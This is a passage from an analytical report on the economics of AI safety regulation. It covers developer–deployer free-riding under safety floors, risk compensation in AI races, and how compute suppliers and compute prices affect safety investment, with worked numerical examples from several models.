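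Bargaining can still protect safety at lower floors. Under the same assumption, with a floor of 0.4, the companies can set the developer's share just below 40%, so that it earns slightly more by investing about 0.2 than by stopping. The specialist then adds 0.3, and the product's safety stays at 0.5. Their combined profit is about 0.37, compared with at most 0.32 if the product only just meets the floor, so they would choose the lower share. The law then reduces safety only at floors above about 0.44, and by at most about 0.06.

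The developer has to agree to this. It earns about 0.16 with the smaller share, but would earn 0.2 by keeping half the revenue and free-riding. A developer with a strong bargaining position might refuse unless the specialist compensated it another way.

### What changes when both companies have a floor

Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.3 from the developer and 0.6 from the final product. Each company then contributes 0.3, receives revenue of 0.3 and spends 0.09. Safety rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and each company earns 0.21, more than it earned without any rule.

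The companies could not have reached this outcome through a simple promise. Once the developer had invested 0.3, the specialist would have preferred to add 0.25, which would earn it 0.2125 instead of 0.21. The developer would then have earned 0.185, less than it earns without an agreement, so it would not have invested the 0.3. The law lets each company invest more without worrying that the other will do less. Laufer and his co-authors prove that some pair of slightly higher floors benefits both companies however they divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

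| Floor | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist's product, 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Specialist's product, 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Developer, 0.3, and final product, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The paper suggests that this shared benefit may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. But in the table, the developer earns most when the strict floor of 0.6 applies only to the specialist. The developer then invests just enough to keep the specialist in the market and takes all the profit. A developer that calls for safety rules without saying who they should cover may therefore want them for its customers.

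Setting minimum safety levels for both companies can also make the product less safe if the minimums are too low. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.1 and the final product 0.45, the developer invests exactly 0.1 and earns 0.215, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

### Tsoy's model with competing firms and negotiated fees

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion. In the paper's setup, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking can damage the agency's reputation. The firms bear this harm, while the developer has no direct liability.

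The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee for access to the model, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell. Extra training data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the one before. The developer's data helps every firm, though less than data a firm collects for its own task.

Each firm adds training until the total reaches a target:

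firm's own training = target − developer's contribution

If the developer contributes more than the firm's target, the firm adds nothing. A hypothetical example can show how the developer decides what to contribute. Suppose there are eight firms, and each loses 25/z to accidents, where z is its total safety training. A unit of data costs 1. Each firm's target is then 5, because a sixth unit would cost more than it saved.

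Suppose also that n units of the developer's data contribute √n to each firm's total, and that the model starts with the equivalent of one free unit. Each unit of the developer's contribution saves every firm one unit of cost. If the developer has enough bargaining power to get half of that saving through its fee, it gains 4√n from the eight firms together. It chooses n = 4, so it buys three units of data beyond the free one. This contributes 2 to each firm's total, and each firm adds 3.

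Suppose a law requires each firm to reach a total of 7. Each unit the developer contributes still saves each firm one unit of cost, and the developer still gets half of the saving. It therefore still contributes 2, and each firm adds 5 instead of 3. If the law required only 4, nothing would change, because the firms already reach 5. Tsoy proves more generally that a minimum requirement on the firms never reduces the developer's investment and can increase it.

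### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the backfire in the earlier paper to its simplified cost curve and its failure to model competition or bargaining directly. The first version of that paper does include a negotiation, but the companies agree on a share of revenue before the developer invests. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate afterward, and this difference in timing seems to matter most.

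A variation on the first example shows why. There is still a single specialist with the same cost curve, but the specialist keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a fee. The companies negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, and it equals half of what the product will earn, net of the specialist's safety costs. Without a rule, the specialist now adds 0.5, the developer still invests 0.25, and the product reaches 0.75.

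Suppose a law then sets a floor of 0.7 for the specialist. If the developer stopped investing, the specialist would have to spend 0.49 on safety instead of 0.25. That would leave less profit to divide, so the developer's fee would fall to 0.105. If the developer keeps investing, it earns 0.1875 after its own costs. Floors up to 0.75 don't change how much it invests, and a floor of 0.9 leads it to invest slightly more, 0.3.

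Changing how the developer is paid is therefore enough to remove the backfire, without adding competing firms or a new cost curve. With a fixed revenue share, the developer's income depends only on how safe the final product is, regardless of who made it safe. If the fee is negotiated later, the developer earns less if it neglects safety, because a less safe model is worth less to the buyer.

The cost curve alone would not prevent the rule from backfiring. Suppose a developer with a fixed revenue share did all the safety work in Tsoy's setting because its contribution exceeded the firms' target. Requiring the firms to meet a floor just below that contribution could still let the developer stop, leaving the firms to do slightly less than it had done. Competition mainly affects how high the firms set their target. Each firm wants to take customers from its rivals, so it invests more in safety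 than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Actual contracts probably fall somewhere between the two models. A developer that publishes one price for access to its AI model doesn't negotiate with each small customer after every safety improvement, but it may lose customers if the model becomes expensive to make safe. A large bank or hospital group can negotiate a lower price or insist on evidence of testing before it signs. So the risk of free-riding should be greatest where deployers are small, have few alternative suppliers, or can't tell how much safety work the developer has done. The firms in Tsoy's model know the developer's investment when they negotiate, but many real customers don't.

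### A rule on the developer alone

In Tsoy's model, safety work can also shift in the opposite direction. If a law requires the developer in the example to raise n from 4 to 9 units, its contribution to safety rises from 2 to 3, but each firm then needs to add only 2 instead of 3 to reach its target. Total safety stays at 5, so the firms' reduction offsets 100% of the developer's increase. The products would become safer only if the law required more than 25 units from the developer.

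| Rule in Tsoy's model | Developer's contribution | Each firm adds | Total safety | Each firm's gain from using the model | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Firms must reach a total of 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.71 | 10.7 |
| Developer must reach n = 9 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 12 |

The profit figures assume that the model would save each firm 12, after running costs, if there were no accidents or safety costs.

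In the model by Laufer and his co-authors, by contrast, a floor of 0.3 on the developer alone raises final safety to 0.55, because the specialist still adds 0.25. Their specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, while Tsoy's firms stop adding safety once they reach a target. Both behaviours are plausible. A company that installs the same content filter on every model adds a fixed amount, but one that tests its chatbot until errors are rare enough works towards a target.

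Although no rule in Tsoy's model reduces total safety, a rule on the developer can still have a large negative spillover. Even then, the rule may save the industry money. In the example, the developer does work once that all eight firms would otherwise repeat, and the nine companies together gain 3. The developer loses 1, which helps explain why it doesn't do the work voluntarily.

Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If the law only transfers part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer charges higher fees to cover it and safety doesn't change. If the law adds new liability, safety investment can rise. But if training cannot prevent many of the accidents, the extra cost may reduce everyone's profits so much that they invest less.

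### What strict rules do to profits

In Tsoy's model, laws too weak to change what firms do don't affect profits, but strict ones reduce them for both the firms and the developer. When the minimum required of the firms rises from 5 to 7, each firm spends 2 more on training and saves only about 1.43 in accident costs. Its gain from using the AI model falls from 2 to about 1.71. The developer's profit falls from 13 to about 10.7 because it bears part of the firms' losses through lower fees.

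If the floor rises above about 11, the developer can no longer cover its costs and leaves the market. Tsoy warns that strict rules could slow adoption in this way. A subsidy for safety training would avoid this problem, but taxpayers would have to pay for it.

Strict floors can also end production in Laufer et al.'s model, but with the paper's simple costs this happens only above a floor of 2, four times the unregulated level. A floor of 0.5 on the specialist alone is enough to reduce its profit to zero. The two models therefore differ on who bears the cost of a strict law for deployers. In Tsoy's model, the developer and firms share it, while in Laufer et al.'s, the developer passes more than the whole cost to the specialist and earns more than before.

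Neither model includes accidents that happen because a company gives up on AI and uses something else. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers. A rule that lowers companies' profits could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm to people outside the contract.

### When the rule covers only some customers

By the theorem, a floor above the unregulated level can't backfire for the products it covers, but this guarantee doesn't extend to other products. Suppose a developer supplies one specialist in Europe and another in Brazil, again with equal revenue shares and unit costs. Its investment now serves both products, so it invests 0.5. Each specialist adds 0.25, and both products reach 0.75.

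Europe then requires a safety level of 0.9. Whether the developer invests 0.5 or 0.25, the European specialist will bring its product to exactly 0.9, so only the Brazilian product still gives the developer a reason to invest. The developer therefore halves its investment to 0.25. The European product rises to 0.9, but the Brazilian one falls to 0.5. The two products' combined safety drops from 1.5 to 1.4, even though Europe's rule was strict.

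This example still depends on fixed revenue shares. If the European specialist could negotiate a lower fee for a less safe model, the developer would have a reason to keep investing in safety, and Brazil would benefit too.

### Safeguards that a deployer cannot replace

Both examples measure safety with a single number, so a unit of the developer's work can replace a unit of the deployer's. This is reasonable for a safeguard that both can provide. For example, a developer can train its model to refuse requests for intimate images, and an app maker can add a filter that blocks them. If a law required only the filter, the developer might do less of that training.

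A travel agency can't do much about other risks. It can't protect the developer's copy of the model weights from thieves, and it is unlikely to find out whether the model could help someone attack a power station. A rule about chatbot errors therefore gives the developer no reason to expect the agency to take over the developer's six weeks of cyber testing. The developer might still cut that testing to save money or staff, but not because a deployer had taken over the work. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training makes less frequent, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. Tsoy also extends the analysis to several kinds of safety and finds similar results, but only where companies can improve each kind separately.

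Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a model can also damage the safeguards it came with, but their analysis assumes that the specialist can only make the product safer or leave its safety unchanged. If adaptation removed half of the developer's safeguards, the developer would have less reason to invest in them even without a rule, and a minimum safety requirement for the specialist might be needed to restore what was lost.

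The outcome also depends on enforcement. Laufer and his co-authors assume strict penalties, and Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. In the first example, with the floor at 0.4, the specialist earns 0.04 if it complies but would earn 0.0625 if it ignored the rule and stopped at 0.25. If the developer stopped investing because it trusted the regulator, and the regulator did not check, the public could end up with a product half as safe as before.

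Researchers could look for free-riding by testing the same developer's models with and without the deployers' safeguards, before and after a rule for deployers takes effect. It would be consistent with free-riding if the finished products met the standard while the underlying models became easier to misuse. Researchers would also need to compare these results with those for models from developers whose customers the rule didn't cover.

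## When a rule covers safeguards but not the speed of development

If a law requires better brakes but sets no speed limit, drivers may use some of the extra safety to drive faster. Economists call this *risk compensation*. People take more risks because a safeguard has made each risky action less dangerous. An AI developer could respond to a safety law in the same way, by building and releasing its next model sooner. In theory, this can make a weak safeguard worse than none, while a strong one still reduces risk. Support for this idea in AI comes mostly from economic models. In one recent experiment on an imaginary AI race, people didn't clearly take more risks when the danger to themselves was lower.

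### How a safeguard can raise risk

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. He concluded that mandatory safety devices had not reduced road deaths in America because drivers had responded by driving less carefully. Some of his data suggested that people inside cars were safer but that more pedestrians died. Later studies have not always found the same effect. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless.

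An invented example shows when the extra speed would outweigh the safeguard. Suppose a developer gains 10 from each unit of speed and expects to lose 8 from accidents. Going faster also costs money, and this cost equals half the square of the speed, v. The law requires a safeguard that removes a share m of the risk from each unit of speed. Then

payoff = 10v − 8(1 − m)v − v²/2

chosen speed = 10 − 8(1 − m)

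total risk = (1 − m) × speed

| Share of risk removed (m) | Chosen speed | Total risk | Total risk if speed had stayed at 2 | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 200% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 0.92 | 0.2 | 40% |

A safeguard that halves the risk at a given speed leads the developer to go three times as fast, so total risk rises by half. One that removes three quarters of the risk at a given speed leaves total risk unchanged, and only a stronger safeguard makes the public safer.

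This result depends on how cautious the developer was before the law. If it expected to lose only 4 from accidents per unit of speed, it would choose a speed of 6, and total risk would be 6. The same safeguard, which halves the risk per unit of speed, would then lead the developer to increase its speed to 8, but total risk would fall to 4. In this example, a safeguard can backfire only if the developer expects to lose more than half of what it gains from speed. A reckless developer has little caution to give up, so a required safeguard is more likely to help.

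Some safeguards also make speed more expensive. If each new model needs six weeks of testing, a developer that releases models more often pays for more tests. If the required safeguard removes half of the risk but adds 4 to the cost of each unit of speed, the developer stays at a speed of 2, and total risk falls from 2 to 1. Risk compensation is therefore more likely with a safeguard that a developer builds once and reuses, such as an image filter, than with one that delays every release.

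The gain from speed could also be smaller than people in the industry assume. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, but mainly if the first company to develop a system gains a lasting advantage, for example by keeping its methods secret or hiring scarce researchers before its rivals do. But companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If a company loses little by arriving second, it has less reason to respond to extra safety by developing faster.

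### Races between states

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar pattern in a model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version improves the state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. Knowledge grows over time, and a state that reaches the highest level can use the technology without risking disaster.

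In one example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster each time a state uses it, both states hold back at first, and both use only the weaker version if the other state catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, each state uses the most powerful version it has at every stage. A safety improvement that reduced this risk from 22% to 16% would therefore increase the overall probability of disaster. Once both states are using the powerful version, further improvements make the race safer.

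The outcome also depends on how much the rivals fear losing to each other, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Bitter rivals are more willing to use the powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. Rivals who fear losing less are more cautious to begin with, so making it safer can reduce their caution more.

The paper distinguishes risk compensation from *moral hazard*, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. A law could create moral hazard if it rewarded developers for installing a safeguard by limiting their liability. In the earlier example, suppose the law halved the developer's expected loss from 8 to 4 but did nothing to protect the public. The developer would speed up from 2 to 6, and total risk would rise from 2 to 6, twice what it would be with a real safeguard that removed half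 of the risk.

Applying these results to AI law requires care. In the model, safety improvements come from research rather than a legal requirement, and the rivals are states, which can't sue each other for damages or lose customers as companies can. Stafford and colleagues prove the result only for level rivals, and only for certain ranges of risk and performance. They rely on numerical calculations when one rival is ahead. They also assume throughout that the rivals settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.

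### Three racing developers in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI developers during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute among serving customers, capability research, and safety research. More capability research shortens the takeoff. Safety research builds knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A developer that slows down therefore reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but also spends longer there.

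A catastrophe at any one developer eliminates the future profits of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, a developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Each developer weighs the danger that another month of delay would avoid against what the month would cost it. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the takeoff. A racing developer accepts the delay only if the hazard falls by at least

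Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule set one research share for all three to maximise their joint profits, the hurdle would be only 0.25%. It would be lower because a joint delay wouldn't change who wins the prize, and because the rule would reflect the danger each developer creates for the others.

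The racing developers put half of their compute into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would put 0.06% of their compute into capability research, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 6%. If the rule could delay the takeoff by at most a year, that probability would still be 47%.

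If the prize no longer depended on speed, developers would slow down almost as much as under the common rule, and the probability would fall to 12%. They would still race a little, because each would ignore most of the danger its speed creates for the others. The contest for the prize and this disregard for others reinforce each other, so the share of the excess risk that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which is removed first. It is 91% if the contest is removed first and 39% if it is removed second.

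### What happens when every developer must do more safety research

Gan also considers a rule that requires every developer to put more of its compute into safety but does not restrict capability research. This is close to the targeted rule discussed here, and the racing developers respond by speeding up.

| Share of compute for safety | Capability research when racing | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common rule on research |
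|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

With a safety share of 25%, Gan's formula for arrival dates gives a takeoff of about 16 months, down from 18. The developers are still much safer than before, but a common rule on research would reduce the risk far more.

The size of the offset is easier to see in a second exercise, where safety research produces 25% more knowledge. If developers kept putting half of their compute into capability research, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise that share to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. The extra speed cancels about a quarter of the gain, and up to 34% when safety research becomes even more productive.

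This is much less than the 200% in the invented example, probably because the developers in Gan's model already race hard for the prize and ignore two thirds of the danger they create. They have less caution to give up than a developer that expects to bear most of the harm itself.

Even so, the model may exaggerate how much developers would speed up, because it gives them no payoff for serving customers. With 25% of compute going to safety and 75% to capability research, none is left for customers. A real company that needed revenue from customers would probably speed up less.

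The calibration is illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses the strength of the contest so that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research. The model assumes the 18 months and derives the 69 months from these inputs. If the racing probability is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so the possible reduction is much smaller. If the racing takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes developers put the assumed half of their compute into capability research.

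### Why the White House accord would not slow the race

The White House accord commits its signatories to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, a developer that keeps all these promises gains as much as before from finishing ahead of its rivals. Its hurdle for accepting another month of delay remains 8.3%, so it has no new reason to slow down.

The accord fails to slow the race, but it does not backfire. If the audits had no effect on safety, the probability of catastrophe would stay at 75%. If they led every developer to raise its safety share to 25%, the probability would fall to 53.6%, even after the developers sped up. The public would be no worse off in either case than without the accord. The accord would backfire only if it made developers speed up by more than its safeguards could offset, and Gan finds no such effect.

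The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work. Gan argues that turning the accord into law would still let each developer decide how fast to develop, since a binding version would cover the same controls.

A promise by one developer to slow down would achieve more than that, but far less than a common rule. If one of the three adopted the very low research share that the common rule would set, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a common rule would bring. The developer that slowed down would also have a reason to break its promise, because keeping it would mean giving up its chance at the prize.

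Gan finds one other way to slow the race. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies release their work late and keep some of it secret. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### When developers would slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so developers can't respond to one another along the way. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge.

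The firms can *race*, by always developing at full speed, or *pace*, by keeping level with safety knowledge. Write α for how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits and β for how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest version, the disaster rate is a constant, λ, whenever technology is ahead of safety. The firms' behaviour then depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, because either could do better by racing.
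- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing no longer is.

Suppose that α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, the firms may pace, and if they do, they face no danger. A safeguard that halves the rate to 0.45 takes it below the lower threshold, which gives both firms a reason to race and so exposes them to a danger they were avoiding. But if they were already racing at 0.9, the same safeguard would halve the danger.

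A rule that helps safety research advance faster has the opposite effect on the firms' incentives. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and the firms can sustain pacing even at a disaster rate of 0.45. A requirement to contain a dangerous model might mainly reduce λ, while a requirement to share safety findings might mainly raise g. A lawmaker worried about speed has reason to prefer the sharing requirement, although many real safeguards would both reduce λ and raise g to some degree.

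Fudenberg and Koh also show that secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its newest models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In some cases, pacing is possible only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. A law that required developers to disclose their internal models early could therefore slow a race without directly limiting the speed of development, which would be a positive spillover.

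The model is not calibrated, so it doesn't show which of these cases describes AI today. It also assumes that firms care only about profit. If they also cared about harm to the public, they would find it easier to slow down together.

### When regulating a race helps

Some rules target unsafe development itself. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when such a rule would help. In its model, each developer can follow safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or ignore them and move s times as fast. A developer that always ignores them has a probability p of losing everything it has earned to a setback. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

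If someone can win the main prize soon, speed matters more than day-to-day income, and the result depends on p:

| Setback probability | What developers tend to do | What is better for them as a group | Effect of regulation that promotes safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Follow precautions | Precautions | None needed |
| Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) | Ignore precautions | Precautions | Helps |
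| Below 1 − 1/s | Ignore precautions | Speed | Can do harm |

If ignoring precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78. Regulation helps over a wider range when there are more than two developers, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them will ignore precautions and win.

The same formulas show how a safeguard could backfire when the law doesn't cover the other precautions. Suppose p is 0.8, so developers follow their precautions and have no setbacks. If the law then requires a safeguard that lowers p to 0.5, each developer does better by ignoring the other precautions and faces a 50% chance of a setback. On average, developers earn about 25% less than if everyone had stayed careful. If the safeguard lowered p to 0.2, they would still ignore the other precautions but would earn about 20% more, because the extra speed would be worth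 the remaining risk.

When the prize would take a long time to win, developers tend to be careful anyway because steady income matters more to them than winning. Han and colleagues find that some developers can be too careful in this case, so less monitoring would make the group better off.

However, the paper measures welfare by what the developers earn. A further analysis includes the harm that setbacks can do to other developers in the race, but not to the public. Someone who worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks would want precautions in many cases where speed is the better choice in the model. The paper's warning that regulation can do harm is therefore about lost innovation, and it doesn't show that safety rules make the public less safe.

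### An experiment with people in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar game with 338 people online. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize.

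Choosing Unsafe more often also raised a player's risk of a setback, which meant losing all their earnings after a win or tie. For players who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. A player in the 90% group who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 45% risk.

This is a rough test of risk compensation, because a safeguard that makes unsafe development less dangerous would resemble a move from the 90% group to the 60% group. The researchers had predicted that people in the 60% group would choose Unsafe more often, but they found practically no difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. People in the 10% group, which was added later, seemed to choose Unsafe more often than the others, but after the first round the difference wasn't significant once the analysis accounted for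 the course of the game.

These results are evidence against strong risk compensation, at least when the risk is always high. If people behave the same after a safeguard cuts the maximum risk from 90% to 60%, the safeguard would prevent a third of the setbacks. But people playing a short game for small sums may pay less attention to these probabilities than a company deciding when to release a model.

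The players responded more clearly to their rivals. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the link between being ahead and choosing Unsafe less often was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

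Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in analyses they hadn't planned in advance, and they warn against reading either as cause and effect. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment didn't test how people behave without one. But if developers do copy each other's risks, then when a safeguard leads one of them to speed up, rivals that the law doesn't cover might speed up too, without the safeguard that made the extra speed less dangerous for the first developer.

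## Whether compute, talent and capital respond to safety terms

Competition for compute, talent and capital can weaken unregulated safety terms only if these resources can move between developers and the people who supply them dislike strict terms. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the first condition much better than the second. All three resources move, although long contracts slow the movement of compute. Compute suppliers seem mostly indifferent to safety terms, some researchers prefer careful employers, and investors have put record sums into a company that refused to drop two of its restrictions. The US defence department, a customer, showed the clearest aversion to strict terms.

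### Who supplies compute and what they ask for

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and a handful of companies own the largest data centres. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents much of its compute from these companies. In April 2026 it agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Between May and October it made agreements worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter, based on the quarterly total of $17 billion in Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

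Compute can move from one developer to another for the right price, as the SpaceXAI agreements show, but only slowly. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $475 billion for Anthropic's compute commitments over the next decade, and says the company can't cancel most of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). With commitments of either size, a developer that extended its cyber testing from six weeks to eight would keep its chips for years. Stricter terms could reduce its compute only when it next needed a contract.

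Suppliers also have little reason to object. A supplier earns the same rent on a chip whether the developer uses it to train a model or to test one. It might care more if it expected a cautious developer to grow slowly and rent less in future, or if it owned shares in the developer, as Nvidia does in Anthropic. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners, so those partners can't use these shares to vote for looser safety terms.

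Amazon and SpaceXAI made their agreements after Anthropic publicly refused to drop two restrictions on military use. This suggests the two companies didn't mind the restrictions much, though they may have charged Anthropic more because of them. It's unclear from the reported totals whether they did, since the totals don't show what a less strict developer would have paid for the same chips.

Governments that control exports have sometimes demanded stricter conditions. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, because of a possible way around their cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department later reversed its ban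 on one of them, Fable 5.

An order like this gives developers a reason to strengthen their safeguards, because a weak safeguard could lose them every foreign customer at once. Chip controls, by contrast, mostly determine which countries can buy compute, and they set few requirements for how long a buyer must test its models. Importing governments can also interfere. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing discouraged its own companies from buying them.

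Developers can also lobby to keep compute away from rivals without changing their own terms. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* says OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Critics quoted in the article accept that American developers worry about safety, but point out that cheap Chinese models threaten those developers' sales.

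Compute is therefore nearly fixed except when developers negotiate new contracts. Compute suppliers appear indifferent to most safety terms, so developers have little to gain by loosening those terms.

### How the price of compute changes safety

A supplier that doesn't care about safety can still affect it through the price of compute. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, competing developers buy compute at a price r and divide it between safety, Xₛ, and performance, Xₚ:

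performance: p = B × Xₚ^β

safety: s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly its results improve with more compute. The number θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as the model becomes more capable. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a developer with s = 9 avoids one nine times out of ten.

The developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. In the main version, a disaster at any developer destroys the prize for everyone and may cause a further loss, d.

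When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it for both purposes. Doing less safety work raises the risk, but building a weaker model lowers it. Jensen and colleagues find that if the developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only when

θ > α / β

Suppose two identical developers each start with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, α and β are both 0.5, and d is zero. The table shows what happens in the model if the price of compute doubles. Each row describes a different possible technology, with A and B chosen to give the same starting risk.

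| θ | Safety compute | Performance compute | Safety's share of all compute | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls 46% | Falls 52% | Rises from 18% to 20% | Rises from 19% to 21% |
| 1 | Falls 50% | Falls 50% | Stays at 20% | Stays at 19% |
| 2 | Falls 56% | Falls 44% | Falls from 25% to 21% | Falls from 19% to 16% |

In the last row, developers devote a smaller share of their compute to safety, but the public becomes safer because the models are less capable. In the first row, the share rises and so does the risk. A researcher who judged developers by their safety share would be wrong in both cases about whether risk rose or fell. This matters for measuring spillovers because the safety share is one of the few terms that outsiders might be able to compare across companies.

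Chip shortages and export controls raise the price of compute for the developers they affect, so their effect on safety depends partly on θ. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that results on some safety tests improve steadily with compute, but they acknowledge that researchers have studied this relationship much less than the growth of performance.

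Cloud companies sometimes give one developer a better price than its rivals, and the paper cites Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. A large enough discount makes a disaster very unlikely as long as d is above zero. Rivals can no longer keep up, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But a moderate discount can increase the risk, even if it goes to a developer that fears disasters more than its rival does. The rival may cut its safety work to stay competitive, and the cautious developer may not do enough extra work to make up for this.

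Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model exactly, so they checked these claims by computer for many combinations of values. They call the results robust observations rather than mathematical proofs. The model also treats the reward for winning as fixed. If developers valued reaching advanced AI sooner for its own sake, a large discount would no longer guarantee safety.

The supplier in this model charges the same price however strict a developer's terms are, so the model doesn't show that strict terms drive compute away. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheaper compute in return for safety commitments. Under such a contract, a developer would attract more compute by becoming stricter.

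### Whether researchers avoid strict employers

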